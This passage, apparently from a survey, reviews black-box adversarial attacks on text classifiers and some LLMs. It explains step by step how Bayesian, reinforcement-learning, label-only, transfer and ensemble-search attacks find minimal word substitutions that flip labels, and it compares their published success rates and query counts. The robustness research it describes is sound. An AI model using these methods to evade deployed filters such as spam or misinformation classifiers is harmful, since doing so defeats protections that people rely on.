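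When the attack finds an adversarial example, it searches again for one with fewer changes. It considers nearby texts at least one change closer to the original, again using the surrogate to decide which to submit. Each success becomes the new starting point, and the attack stops after a set number of queries without another success. Unlike restoring words one at a time, which can only remove edits, this method can also replace two edits with a different one if the search radius allows. The number of changes in the final example is still only an upper bound on the fewest needed to fool the classifier.

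Lee and colleagues compared their Bayesian attack with several earlier attacks, each time using the same substitutes as the earlier attack. The table gives the results against BERT for three of these comparisons, with the earlier attack's figure first and the Bayesian attack's second.

| Texts | Earlier attack and substitutes | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | PWWS, WordNet | 57.1% / 77.4% | 18.3% / 17.8% | 367 / 217 |
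| AG's News | TextFooler, embedding | 84.7% / 96.0% | 24.9% / 18.9% | 346 / 154 |
| AG's News | Particle swarm, HowNet | 67.2% / 70.8% | 21.2% / 15.5% | 65,860 / 5,176 |
| IMDB | PWWS, WordNet | 97.6% / 99.6% | 4.5% / 4.1% | 1,672 / 449 |
| IMDB | TextFooler, embedding | 99.1% / 99.6% | 8.6% / 6.1% | 712 / 339 |
| IMDB | Particle swarm, HowNet | 100.0% / 100.0% | 3.8% / 3.3% | 113,343 / 352 |

The difference in success is largest on the short news items, where an attack has fewer words to change. On IMDB nearly every attack succeeds, and the advantage is mostly in needing fewer queries. The swarm needed more than 300 times as many.

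The average percentage of words changed understates the Bayesian attack's improvement over PWWS, because each average covers only the texts on which that attack succeeded. A stronger attack also succeeds on harder texts, which tend to need more changes. Of 500 news items, PWWS fooled the classifier on 267, the Bayesian attack on 363, and both on 262. On those 262 items, PWWS changed 17.8% of the words and the Bayesian attack 14.0%, a gap of 3.8 points, compared with 0.5 between the overall averages. PWWS also succeeded on five items where the Bayesian attack failed, so even the stronger search did not find every adversarial example.

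In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a restaurant review begins "Food is fantastic and exceptionally clean!" TextFooler changed four words of the review before BERT classified it as negative. The Bayesian attack changed only two, replacing "fantastic" with "gorgeous" and "clean" with "unpolluted". If both replacements count as permitted, the smallest change that makes BERT misclassify the review is at most two words. TextFooler's result alone would have put that upper bound at four.

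### Reinforcement learning

A Bayesian attack fits a new surrogate for every text. With *reinforcement learning*, an attacker can instead learn from many texts what kinds of edit the victim model is vulnerable to. The attacker trains a *policy*, a neural network that proposes edits, by submitting its proposals to the victim model and rewarding those that work. A common training rule changes the policy's parameters θ in the direction

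(r − b) × ∇_θ log P_θ(x′|x)

where P_θ(x′|x) is the probability that the policy turns x into x′, r is the reward for doing so, and b is a baseline. If a rewrite earns more than the baseline, the policy becomes more likely to produce it, and if it earns less, the policy becomes less likely to. This needs the gradients of the policy but not those of the victim model.

Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, trained a network that rewrites a whole text, using both paraphrases and typos. They first trained it on five million pairs of paraphrases, to which they added random typos. This taught it to reword text, though not to fool a classifier. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

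r = R_A + 0.5 × R_S + 0.25 × R_L

R_A is one minus the probability of the correct class, R_S measures similarity in meaning, and R_L measures similarity in spelling. The baseline was the reward for the rewrite the network produces by always picking the most probable next word or character. Training therefore makes a random variation more likely only if its reward is higher than this baseline.

The attack lowered the accuracy of a word-based convolutional network on IMDB from 90.0% to 18.5%, a relative fall of 79%. The relative fall was 38% when the same rewriting network was used without reinforcement learning, and 69% for DeepWordBug. For a character-based network on AG's News, the relative falls were 72% for the full attack, 34% without reinforcement learning and 66% for DeepWordBug. On both datasets, more than half of the full attack's effect depended on what the rewriting network had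 learned from the victim model. Crowd workers' labels for 100 successful rewrites matched the original labels in 94.6% of cases.

The two similarity rewards discourage large changes on average, but they do not make the network minimize the change to a particular text. The network also has no search step that could undo an unnecessary edit.

*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains only the component that suggests replacement words and leaves the rest to a greedy search. This component, the policy, is a BERT model that predicts masked words, and only about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters are trained. During training, it fills randomly chosen positions, and the reward, used without a baseline, is the drop in the victim model's probability for the correct class. At attack time, the attacker ranks words by the effect of deleting each one, takes the top three, and tries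 up to 40 of the policy's suggestions for each until the label changes. The policy replaces the fixed synonym list that the greedy attacker relies on, but the search can still commit to a poor first edit, and it does not try to make the change smaller after it succeeds.

The table shows results against BERT classifiers on three natural language inference tests. SNLI and MNLI are standard collections of sentence pairs, and the "mismatched" part of MNLI comes from genres absent from its training data. "Untrained" means the same attack with ordinary BERT in place of the trained policy.

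| Test | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Queries | Words or word pieces changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | RL-ATTACK | 2.0% | 13 | 5.1% |
| SNLI | Untrained | 5.7% | 18 | 6.0% |
| SNLI | TextFooler | 4.0% | 60 | 18.5% |
| MNLI, matched | RL-ATTACK | 0.9% | 15 | 3.2% |
| MNLI, matched | Untrained | 3.0% | 14 | 4.5% |
| MNLI, matched | TextFooler | 9.6% | 78 | 15.2% |
| MNLI, mismatched | RL-ATTACK | 0.8% | 16 | 3.0% |
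| MNLI, mismatched | Untrained | 2.1% | 32 | 4.2% |
| MNLI, mismatched | TextFooler | 8.3% | 86 | 14.6% |

Training helps on all three tests, but the untrained version already leaves accuracy below 6%, so much of the advantage over TextFooler on MNLI has little to do with reinforcement learning. A more likely cause is that the attack can use almost any word or word piece in BERT's vocabulary, while TextFooler has to choose synonyms. In one example, replacing the full stop after "people" with the letter "g" changed BERT's answer from "entailment" to "neutral". That edit doesn't change the correct answer, but in an inference task, swapping one noun for another easily can. Chen and colleagues tested a reward for similarity in meaning but left it out of the final version, and they checked the results only with an automatic similarity score.

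The 13 to 16 queries per text also exclude those made during training, when the attacker has to query the victim model for every proposed rewrite. Chen and colleagues consider this a minor cost because they train offline against cheap models. It matters more to an attacker who pays for each call to a commercial classifier and would need to attack many texts to recover the cost of training.

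## How do attacks work when the classifier returns only a label?

The greedy, genetic, sampling and model-guided attacks described so far all use the classifier's scores to tell a promising edit from a useless one. An attacker who sees only the label cannot do this, because most small edits leave the label unchanged.

In the invented example from earlier, replacing word A, B or C alone lowers the probability of the correct class but leaves it above 0.5, so an attacker who sees only labels gets "positive" all three times. An attacker who deletes words one at a time to rank them also usually gets the same label every time. Replacing B and C together would fool the classifier, but a 20-word review with five substitutes per word has 4,750 possible two-word changes, and the attacker learns nothing from a failed attempt about which one to try next.

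### Starting from a wrong answer

The usual solution is to search in reverse. The attacker first changes so many words that the classifier errs, and then works back towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Lowd and Meek's algorithm for spam filters did much the same in 2005. Saxena (2020), in *TextDecepter*, presented a label-only attack on newer text classifiers in August 2020. Four months later, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, published a three-step attack whose first step many later attacks reuse. Its aim is to

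maximise Sim(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ y

Sim is the similarity in meaning between the original and the altered text, as measured by a neural network that the attacker runs. The attacker can therefore still rank the candidates by a score, and calculating it takes no queries. The classifier's label only rules out candidates that the classifier gets right. The steps are:

1. *Change many words.* Pick 30% of the words at random. Replace them one by one with random synonyms, chosen from the 50 nearest words in a counter-fitted embedding that are the same part of speech. Submit the text after each replacement and stop when the label changes.
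2. *Restore original words.* Put each original word back on its own and note which restorations leave the label wrong. Then restore those words one after another, starting with the one that brings the text closest to the original, and stop just before the label becomes correct again.
3. *Move the remaining substitutes closer.* Exchange them for synonyms that make the text more similar to the original, as long as the label stays wrong.

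If the first step replaced A, B and C in the example, the attacker can restore A but not B or C, leaving the smallest change that works. Labels are useful here because the text is close to the *decision boundary*, the border between texts the classifier labels correctly and texts it mislabels, so a single edit often changes the label.

The table shows the average share of words changed after each step when Maheshwary and colleagues attacked BERT.

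| Texts | After random replacement | After restoration | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 20.1% | 6.0% | 3.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 24.3% | 9.7% | 6.7% |
| SNLI pairs | 34.6% | 21.0% | 16.7% |

For an average IMDB review, this means about 43 changed words at first, 13 after restoration and 7 at the end.

The refinement step uses a genetic algorithm in which fitness is similarity to the original text, since the class probabilities are unavailable. Each mutation first restores an original word. If the classifier then labels the text correctly, the mutation tries up to 50 synonyms instead. One mutation can take 51 queries, so a generation of 30 texts can take about 1,500.

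Maheshwary and colleagues' label-only attack lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 1.1%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler, and changed about half as many words. This doesn't show that labels are more useful than scores, because the attacks differ in other ways. TextFooler never undoes an edit and requires a minimum similarity to the original, whereas the label-only attack maximises similarity without setting a minimum. Maheshwary and colleagues also report no query budget. In one of their examples, the attack changes "ski" to "skating" in a sentence about resorts, which changes the correct label as well as BERT's prediction.

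### Better ways to refine the text

Later attacks mostly kept the random start and looked for a more efficient third step. TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, both from 2022, replaced the genetic algorithm with directions estimated in an embedding. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes both. TextHoaxer represents the changes to a text as a table of numbers and adjusts it to keep the meaning close to the original and the changes few. LeapAttack moves the text towards the decision boundary, estimates the next direction from random samples, and then picks real words that fit it. Both are still black-box attacks because they estimate gradients from labels alone, but the estimates use up queries and can be inaccurate.

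*SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) returned to plain word swaps. For each changed word, the attack samples a few synonyms and picks an "anchor", the one closest in meaning to the original word among those that keep the label wrong. It then tests other synonyms near the anchor, starting with those most similar to the original word, and takes the first that keeps the label wrong. To build the next version, it starts again from the original text and inserts the improved substitutes one at a time until the classifier errs, leaving out any that remain.

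HQA-Attack also changes the restoration step by ranking the remaining restorations again after each one. Earlier attacks ranked them only once, but each restored word changes the text and can make the ranking outdated. For n changed words, the new step takes at most n(n + 1)/2 queries, or 946 when n is 43, but far fewer if most restorations succeed at the first attempt. When Liu and colleagues used this restoration step in LeapAttack, the share of words it changed against a convolutional network fell only slightly, from 12.8% to 12.0% on AG's News and from 3.9% to 3.8% on IMDB.

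To refine a remaining substitute, HQA-Attack samples five synonyms and keeps the *transition word*, the one that makes the text most similar to the original while the label stays wrong. It then samples five synonyms of the transition word and estimates which direction in the embedding increases the similarity:

u = Σ_j α_j (v_j − v̄), where α_j = (s_j − s̄) / Σ_l |s_l − s̄|

Here v̄ is the vector of the transition word, and s̄ is the similarity between the original text and the text containing that word. v_j and s_j are the same quantities for the j-th sampled synonym. Each synonym shifts u towards itself if it increases the similarity and away if it lowers it. Estimating u takes no queries because it depends only on similarity. The attack then queries the classifier to find a synonym in roughly that direction that keeps the label wrong.

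The table gives the share of words changed against BERT when each attack could make 1,000 queries per text.

| Attack | MR | AG's News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack of Maheshwary and colleagues | 14.5% | 17.8% | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| TextHoaxer | 11.9% | 15.8% | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| LeapAttack | 14.6% | 16.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| HQA-Attack | 11.1% | 11.0% | 6.8% | 3.6% |

All four attacks begin with the same random replacement, which determines whether they succeed, so they left BERT with the same accuracy, at most 2.8%. They differ only in how close they then bring the text to the original. HQA-Attack's advantage is large on AG's News and small on the short MR sentences. Against Google's commercial sentiment classifier, with 350 queries for each of 100 MR sentences, HQA-Attack and TextHoaxer changed almost the same share of words (7.1% and 7.2%), but HQA-Attack's texts scored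 higher on similarity.

Restoring original words accounts for most of the reduction in changed words. Against the convolutional network, random replacement alone changed 31.0% of the words in IMDB reviews. HQA-Attack changed 3.9% without its guided refinement and 3.3% with it.

### Sampling with very few queries

Once a text fools the classifier, the labels can also show which words matter. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) estimates each word's importance from the label changes that earlier substitutions caused, and uses these estimates to guide the search for a smaller change.

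LBA, an attack from July 2026, combines such a record with Metropolis–Hastings sampling. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, object that earlier label-only attacks settle one position after another and seldom return to a decision. Their attack starts with the usual random replacement and restoration, and then repeats four steps:

1. Choose one of the changed positions at random and put a random synonym there.
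2. Calculate the probability of accepting the new text.
3. If the sampler rejects the text, go back to the first step without querying the victim model. If it accepts the text, submit it.
4. If the label is wrong, update the record of which positions matter and restore any original words that the attack can do without.

The target distribution, which determines the acceptance probability, is the product of two parts. The first is higher for positions that have often led to a wrong label. The second is a weighted sum that gives half the weight to reducing the number of changed words, a quarter to similarity in meaning, and the rest to grammar and fluency. The attacker can calculate both without querying the classifier. The earlier samplers of Zhang and colleagues and of Ni and colleagues include the classifier's score in the target distribution, so they need queries even for proposals they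 reject.

Guo and colleagues attacked BERT with 500 texts from each of four datasets. Their query budget included the queries used for the random start. The table shows the share of words changed at the lowest and highest budgets.

| Texts | Queries | TextHoaxer | HQA-Attack | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 21.6% | 25.2% | 14.0% |
| MR | 150 | 15.8% | 14.4% | 12.1% |
| AG's News | 100 | 25.4% | 33.7% | 14.3% |
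| AG's News | 300 | 17.7% | 14.9% | 12.7% |
| Yelp | 200 | 17.2% | 23.7% | 8.2% |
| Yelp | 600 | 11.3% | 12.9% | 6.6% |
| IMDB | 400 | 14.1% | 17.9% | 4.2% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 8.8% | 10.1% | 3.7% |

At the lowest query budgets, LBA changed 35% fewer words than the next-best label-only attack on MR and 70% fewer on IMDB. The average reduction over the four datasets is about 50%, less than the 56% that Guo and colleagues report. The gap narrows with more queries and weaker victim models. With 1,000 queries against an LSTM on IMDB, HQA-Attack changed 2.2% of the words and LBA changed 1.9%.

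Large language models were harder to fool with few changes. With 50 queries per MR sentence, the random start fooled Llama 2 on 89.6% of the sentences, and LBA then reduced the changes to 14.9% of the words. For a model that Guo and colleagues call GPT-4o, the figures were 71.7% and 19.8%. They give the identifier of a text-to-speech model, so it is unclear which model they tested. On Yelp reviews, with 200 queries, the attack succeeded on only 50.7% of the reviews and changed 22.3% of the words.

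LBA can sample only positions that the random start changed, so it may still miss a smaller change that involves other words. Guo and colleagues also cite the sampler's convergence guarantee, but the standard guarantee applies to long runs with a fixed target distribution. LBA updates its target during the attack and may stop after 50 queries.

The figures also depend heavily on the setup. With 1,000 queries against BERT on IMDB, HQA-Attack changed 3.6% of the words in its own paper and 10.1% in the LBA experiments. The two papers used different test samples and may have used different versions of BERT or counted queries differently. Comparisons within one paper are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

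### Running several attacks in turn

Attacks that search differently often succeed on different texts. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, August 2026) builds chains of three attacks from seven existing label-only ones. Each attack in a chain starts from the original text and may use whatever remains of a shared budget of 1,000 queries. The chain stops when an attack fools the classifier with at most 10% of the words changed and a similarity score of at least 0.9.

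Chen and colleagues chose a chain of three attacks by running a genetic search on 100 MR sentences with BERT as the victim model, looking for a high success rate and few changed words. They selected HQA-Attack, followed by VIWHard and then TextHacker. VIWHard uses a separate, locally trained model to find important words. Only 210 chains of three are possible, and a search with 30 chains in each of 10 generations could test about that many, so the genetic search may have saved little computation over trying them all.

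Chen and colleagues then used the same chain on other datasets and victim models without adjusting it. Each cell in the table gives the chain's success rate and then that of the best single attack in the same setting.

| Victim model | SST-2 | AG's News | Yahoo | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 52.3% / 36.5% | 60.3% / 59.1% | 79.8% / 76.1% | 85.2% / 81.4% |
| LSTM | 38.7% / 29.6% | 42.5% / 42.2% | 66.1% / 62.2% | 89.3% / 81.4% |
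| DistilBERT | 44.8% / 43.8% | 36.8% / 32.5% | 61.2% / 55.6% | 75.1% / 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5, prompted only | 48.7% / 47.2% | 60.4% / 53.6% | 51.5% / 49.4% | 40.1% / 38.3% |
| Qwen2.5, trained for the task | 42.0% / 37.5% | 41.2% / 40.4% | 56.5% / 55.8% | 64.2% / 61.3% |

The chain is always ahead, but by less than two percentage points in eight of the 20 cases. In another result, a chain of HQA-Attack, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack, in that order, succeeded on 49.5% of the Yahoo texts against the trained Qwen2.5, while HQA-Attack alone succeeded on 55.8%. This raises a question about the figures, because if the first attack can use the full budget, adding others after it should not lower the success rate, apart from chance.

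The single attacks also rank differently depending on the victim model. On AG's News, HQA-Attack succeeded on 40.4% of texts against the trained version of Qwen2.5 and on 19.3% against the version that only received a prompt. For VIWHard, the figures were 14.6% and 45.4%. A tester who used only HQA-Attack would have judged the prompted version more robust, and one who used only VIWHard would have concluded the opposite. However, HQA-Attack beat SSPAttack in all 20 combinations of model and dataset.

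### Attacks made on substitute models

An attacker who sees only labels can also use a *transfer attack*, crafting texts against substitute models whose scores are available and then trying them on the victim model.

Texts that only just fool one model may not fool another. Maheshwary and colleagues altered IMDB reviews to fool BERT, then tested them on two other classifiers. A convolutional network's accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 85.0%, and an LSTM's from 89.8% to 86.9%. Their SNLI examples, which had a much larger share of changed words, transferred better. They lowered the accuracy of two other networks, one from 86.0% to 53.0% and the other from 84.0% to 38.5%. Some of those changes may have altered the correct answer, as "skating" did.

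Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, published in May 2026, use four substitutes at once. To attack BERT, they use an LSTM, a convolutional network and two close relatives of BERT called ALBERT and RoBERTa. The attack combines their scores into one measure of confidence in the correct class:

δ(x′) = Σ_n w_n × [ M_n(x′, y) − max_{y′≠y} M_n(x′, y′) ]

M_n(x′, y) is the probability that substitute n gives to class y, and w_n is the weight of that substitute. The attack ranks words by the effect of deleting them and makes the replacements that lower δ most. It first exceeds the permitted distance from the original, going up to 0.20, and then undoes the least useful replacements until the distance is at most 0.15. It repeats this ten times for each of four sets of weights. It then favors texts that still lower the substitutes' confidence when some of the changed words are swapped for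 close synonyms, and submits the best ten to the victim model.

With those ten queries, SEP-Attack succeeded against BERT on 70.2% of MR sentences, 58.8% of AG's News items, 93.0% of Yelp reviews and 99.1% of IMDB reviews. Six other attacks queried the victim model directly, with 100 queries each, and the best of them reached 63.1%, 40.5%, 45.9% and 45.4% on the same four datasets. SEP-Attack did better when it went further past the limit before restoring words. When it stopped at 0.175 instead of 0.20, its success rate on AG's News fell to 50.2%. Choosing the weights at random or leaving out the final ranking lowered that rate by less than two points.

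The comparison favours SEP-Attack on long texts. An average IMDB review has 215 words, so TextFooler cannot finish ranking its words with 100 queries. It succeeded on 7.1% of reviews in this comparison, far fewer than in Jin and colleagues' experiments, where it averaged more than 1,000 queries per review. Liu and colleagues also do not say whether the other attacks had to stay within the same distance limit.

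Attacks transferred less well when the victim model differed more from the substitutes. SEP-Attack succeeded on 64.1% of Yelp reviews against Alibaba's commercial classifier and 75.3% against Google's. Against three older language models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, it succeeded on 64% to 73% of Yelp reviews but only 32% to 42% of AG's News items.

A successful transfer attack shows little about how small the change could have been. SEP-Attack restores original words only until the text is within the distance limit, and never checks whether the victim model would still misclassify the text with fewer changes. An attacker with queries left could keep restoring words, using the transferred text instead of a random starting point.

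### When the queries run out

A score-guided attack starts from the original text, so if its queries run out, it usually has no adversarial example. A label-only attack that works backwards first finds an adversarial example, then reduces the number of changes. If its queries run out during the second step, it still returns an adversarial example, but one with more changes than necessary. Guo and colleagues' results for BERT on MR sentences show this difference.

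| Queries | TextFooler's success rate | Words TextFooler changed | HQA-Attack's success rate | Words HQA-Attack changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.7% | 11.4% | 90.7% | 25.2% |
| 100 | 51.9% | 13.9% | 93.6% | 16.2% |
| 150 | 73.2% | 14.9% | 94.6% | 14.4% |

With more queries, TextFooler succeeds on many more sentences. Its average change rises slightly, probably because the additional sentences are harder to attack. HQA-Attack succeeds on most sentences even at the lowest query budget, but its average change falls by more than two-fifths as the budget grows. BERT is the same in every row, so a tester who saw only HQA-Attack's first row would greatly overestimate how much change BERT withstands.

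Long texts need more queries just to reach the refinement step. For a 215-word review, an attack may use 64 queries for random replacement, another 64 to test the restorations individually, and up to 64 more to restore the words one after another. An attack limited to 100 queries could run out before it finishes restoring words.

If an evaluation limits the number of changed words, attacks that exceed the limit because of this excess count as failures. HQA-Attack's random start fooled BERT on about 97% of the AG's News items that BERT had classified correctly. The OASIS experiments accepted only texts with at most 10% of the words changed and a high similarity score, and there HQA-Attack succeeded on 32.5% of the AG's News items that DistilBERT had classified correctly. The victim models differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the stricter rules. A low query budget therefore makes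 the classifier seem harder to fool when changes are limited, and makes the necessary change seem larger when they aren't.

The extra changes can also alter the meaning. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label MR sentences that HQA-Attack had altered with a budget of 100 queries, and the answers matched the original label only 65.2% of the time. In the HQA-Attack paper, whose main experiments allowed 1,000 queries, the figure was 87.4%. The two studies used different volunteers and sentences, so the budget may not explain the whole gap.

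## Does a better search algorithm find more adversarial examples?

A better search algorithm can find adversarial examples that a weaker one misses, but published success rates often make the advantage look larger than it is. Researchers who propose a new search often also change the search space, by allowing new kinds of edits or loosening the constraints. A larger search space usually contains more adversarial examples, so even the old search would succeed more often there. Yoo and colleagues point out that readers can't tell which change raised the success rate unless researchers also test the new search in the old search space.

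### Two changes at once

Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had reported for their genetic attack. But TextFooler allowed swaps between words with an embedding similarity as low as 0.5, whereas the genetic attack required at least 0.75. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples*, the genetic search succeeded more often. They also kept TextFooler's search but tightened its rules on meaning and grammar, which lowered its success rate from over 80% to under 20%.

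TextAttack's documentation page *Benchmarking Search Algorithms for Generating NLP Adversarial Examples* advises against comparing the library's ready-made attacks directly, because each has its own constraints.

Recent work still compares attacks that search different spaces. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) adds a new way of ranking words to an attack based on beam search, and also lets the attack delete words. Deletion enlarges the search space, so comparing the complete new attack with the old one cannot isolate the effect of the new ranking. In the OASIS experiments, Chen and colleagues held every attack to the same limits, but the attacks still drew their substitute words from different sources. VIWHard, for example, takes them from a masked language model.

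Attacks being compared sometimes differ in query budget too. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, compared one of their attacks with CLARE, which uses a masked language model and can make more kinds of edit. Against DistilBERT on AG's News, CLARE succeeded on 97% of items and their attack on 72%. But CLARE used 8,113 queries per successful attack and theirs used 138, so the difference in success rate could come from the search, the edits or the number of queries.

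### Different searches in the same space

In 2020, Yoo and colleagues ran the main search algorithms in three fixed search spaces. The first took substitutes from counter-fitted GloVe embeddings, the second from HowNet and the third from WordNet. In all three, a substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and a search could not change the same word twice. Each altered text also needed a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original. For the GloVe and HowNet spaces, they measured this with BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts using BERT's vectors. For the WordNet space, they used a sentence-similarity model. The GloVe space also required a similarity of 0.9 between each word and its substitute.

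Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT and an LSTM on 1,000 Yelp reviews and 500 MR sentences. They also attacked BERT on 1,000 SNLI pairs. The table gives the success rates for BERT on Yelp, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Search | GloVe | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked search, words in random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Ranked search, unknown symbol in place of each word | 33.2% (187) | 92.3% (344) | 55.3% (232) |
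| Ranked search, PWWS ranking | 35.3% (259) | 95.1% (1,300) | 58.2% (395) |
| Genetic search | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) |
| Full greedy search | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

The search space affects the success rate more than the algorithm does. With GloVe substitutes, going from the weakest search to the strongest adds 17 percentage points but takes more than 300 times as many queries. Switching from GloVe to HowNet adds 54 points for full greedy search. In all five combinations of model and dataset, the least successful search with HowNet substitutes beats the most successful one with GloVe substitutes. HowNet offers more substitutes per word, but its search space also lacks the rule on similarity between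 swapped words, so the benchmark doesn't separate the effect of more choice from that of looser rules.

Within a single search space, extra queries raise the success rate less and less. Across all 15 combinations of model, dataset and search space, the average success rate of beam search with width eight was 2.1 percentage points higher than that of full greedy search. Particle swarm search added another 1.2 points, mostly from BERT on Yelp, and typically needed about six times as many queries as beam search. Genetic search had a higher success rate than beam search in only one of the 15 combinations, although it used more queries in 11 of them.

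These results also suggest that greedy search rarely falls into the trap in the earlier invented example, where it committed to word A and missed the smaller change to B and C. If such traps were common, beam search would do much better than greedy search. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on models such as BERT may be roughly *submodular*, meaning that an edit adds less when the text already contains other edits, and greedy search usually does well on such problems. The comparison with beam search is only indirect evidence, however, because a beam of width eight can miss the same combinations.

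A small query budget changes which search finds the most adversarial examples. On Yelp and MR, ranked search finds many within its first few queries, and full greedy and beam search overtake it only later. The genetic and swarm searches lag behind all three. On the short SNLI pairs, ranking isn't worth the queries it uses, and the other searches find more adversarial examples with the same budget. Lv and colleagues found a similar pattern among greedy attacks on BERT. With few queries, BufferSearch found several times as many adversarial examples as TextFooler and PWWS, but the success rates converged as the budget grew.

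Yoo and colleagues therefore recommend beam search for texts of one or two sentences and ranked search for longer texts, unless the tester wants the highest success rate however much computation the search takes. When Morris and colleagues evaluated the attacks in the TextAttack library, they used only 100 IMDB reviews because the genetic and swarm attacks needed more than four days for 1,000.

### Estimating a direction from neighbouring words

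In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) set out to improve on these searches with a *zeroth-order* attack, which estimates a gradient from the victim model's scores alone. The idea comes from attacks on images. An attacker can estimate the slope for a pixel by making it slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and dividing the difference in the scores by the difference in brightness. Words can't be changed by such small amounts, so Berger and colleagues replace a word with its neighbours in an embedding and measure how the score changes in each direction.

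Let g be the score the attacker wants to raise, which compares the log-probabilities of the strongest wrong class and the correct class. The attack first ranks the words by replacing each with an unknown symbol. For the word at the current position, with embedding e, it then does the following:

1. Sample n neighbouring words, with embeddings e_1 to e_n.
2. Submit the text with each neighbour in place of the word, and stop if one of them changes the label.
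3. Calculate the average direction in which the score rises:

   v = (1/n) × Σ_k [ (g(x_k) − g(x)) / μ_k ] × u_k

4. Move from e to e + γv, where γ sets the size of the step, and take the nearest real word.
5. Submit the text with that word, and keep the word unless it lowers the score.

Here x is the current text and x_k is the text with the k-th neighbour. μ_k is the distance from e to e_k, and u_k is the unit vector in that direction. Suppose one neighbour, at a distance of 0.5, raises the score by 0.10. Its slope is 0.2, so it pulls the estimate towards itself. Another, at a distance of 0.4, lowers the score by 0.04. Its slope is −0.1, so it pushes the estimate away. HQA-Attack computes its estimate in much the same way but without queries, whereas this method uses one query for every sampled neighbour.

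The method assumes that the score changes smoothly across the embedding. It also needs enough neighbours to sample, and there were hardly any under Yoo and colleagues' GloVe constraints. Berger and colleagues counted the neighbours with a similarity of 0.9 or more for all 65,713 words in the embedding and found an average of 0.72 per word. The average was 2.63 among words with at least one such neighbour, so only about 27% of the words had any. The rules on BERTScore and part of speech remove some of these neighbours as well.

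A search space like that can be small enough to search completely. If five words of a 20-word review have three permitted substitutes each, there are only 4^5 − 1 = 1,023 altered texts. The strongest searches in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, beam search and particle swarm optimization, both reached 21.8% for BERT on MR sentences with GloVe substitutes, probably because they had found nearly every adversarial example available.

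Under these strict constraints, the zeroth-order attack succeeded on 20.4% of MR sentences and full greedy search on 20.6%, with about the same number of queries. Calculating a direction contributed little, because the attack first samples up to ten neighbours, which usually covers every permitted substitute.

### Choosing substitutes at random

Berger and colleagues compared the guided searches with two random ones. The first goes through the words once in random order and tries one random substitute for each. The second, repeated random choice, repeatedly goes through the text until the label changes or it reaches the maximum number of tries. The table gives the success rate against BERT on MR sentences, followed by the share of words changed. "Looser" means the similarity thresholds are 0.7 instead of 0.9.

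| Search | Strict constraints | Looser constraints | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 8 | 21.8% / 10.1% | 90.2% / 14.3% | 100.0% / 8.9% |
| Full greedy search | 20.6% / 9.6% | 84.6% / 14.2% | 100.0% / 9.2% |
| Ranked search, deleting each word | 17.0% / 11.7% | 78.8% / 20.1% | 99.8% / 16.4% |
| Repeated random choice | 17.3% / 13.9% | 63.9% / 27.9% | 98.7% / 37.5% |
| One random pass | 11.5% / 11.9% | 33.6% / 20.4% | 68.3% / 50.6% |

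Repeated random choice performs nearly as well as greedy search both under strict constraints and without any. Without constraints, it averaged 16 queries per text, compared with 1,112 for greedy search. Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's constraints are too strict and its victim models too easy to fool for research on search algorithms to mean much.

In their own experiments with looser constraints, however, better search did find more adversarial examples. Greedy search succeeded on 21 percentage points more sentences than repeated random choice, and beam search on 26 points more. The zeroth-order attack reached 60.5%, well below ranked search, although the two used almost the same number of queries. The differences were smaller on SNLI pairs, where repeated random choice succeeded on 84.5% and greedy search on 89.1%.

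The "random" search is not fully random, because it submits the text to the victim model after every swap and discards the swap if the score gets worse. It can also replace the same word several times, which the other searches cannot, so a comparison meant to test the search algorithm also changed the search space. Each new substitute is a neighbour of the current word rather than the original one, so without constraints a word can drift far from its original meaning.

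### When the search makes a difference

The two studies are easier to reconcile if the constraints are treated as a limit on how much the attacker can change the text. A similarity requirement on the whole text restricts the number of edits, because each edit uses up some of the allowed change. If very few substitutes are available, every search soon tries the same ones, and if there is no limit on change, even a poor search can keep replacing words until the label flips. The choice of search therefore affects the success rate most when the attacker has many substitutes but can use only some of them.

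Yoo and colleagues' results for BERT on MR sentences fit this explanation. With GloVe substitutions, ranking by deletion succeeded on 17.0% of sentences and full greedy search on 20.6%. With HowNet substitutions, the figures were 53.6% and 78.6%. HowNet offers many more substitutions, but the texts are short and must keep a BERTScore of 0.9, so a search that chooses its first substitutions badly can make few more.

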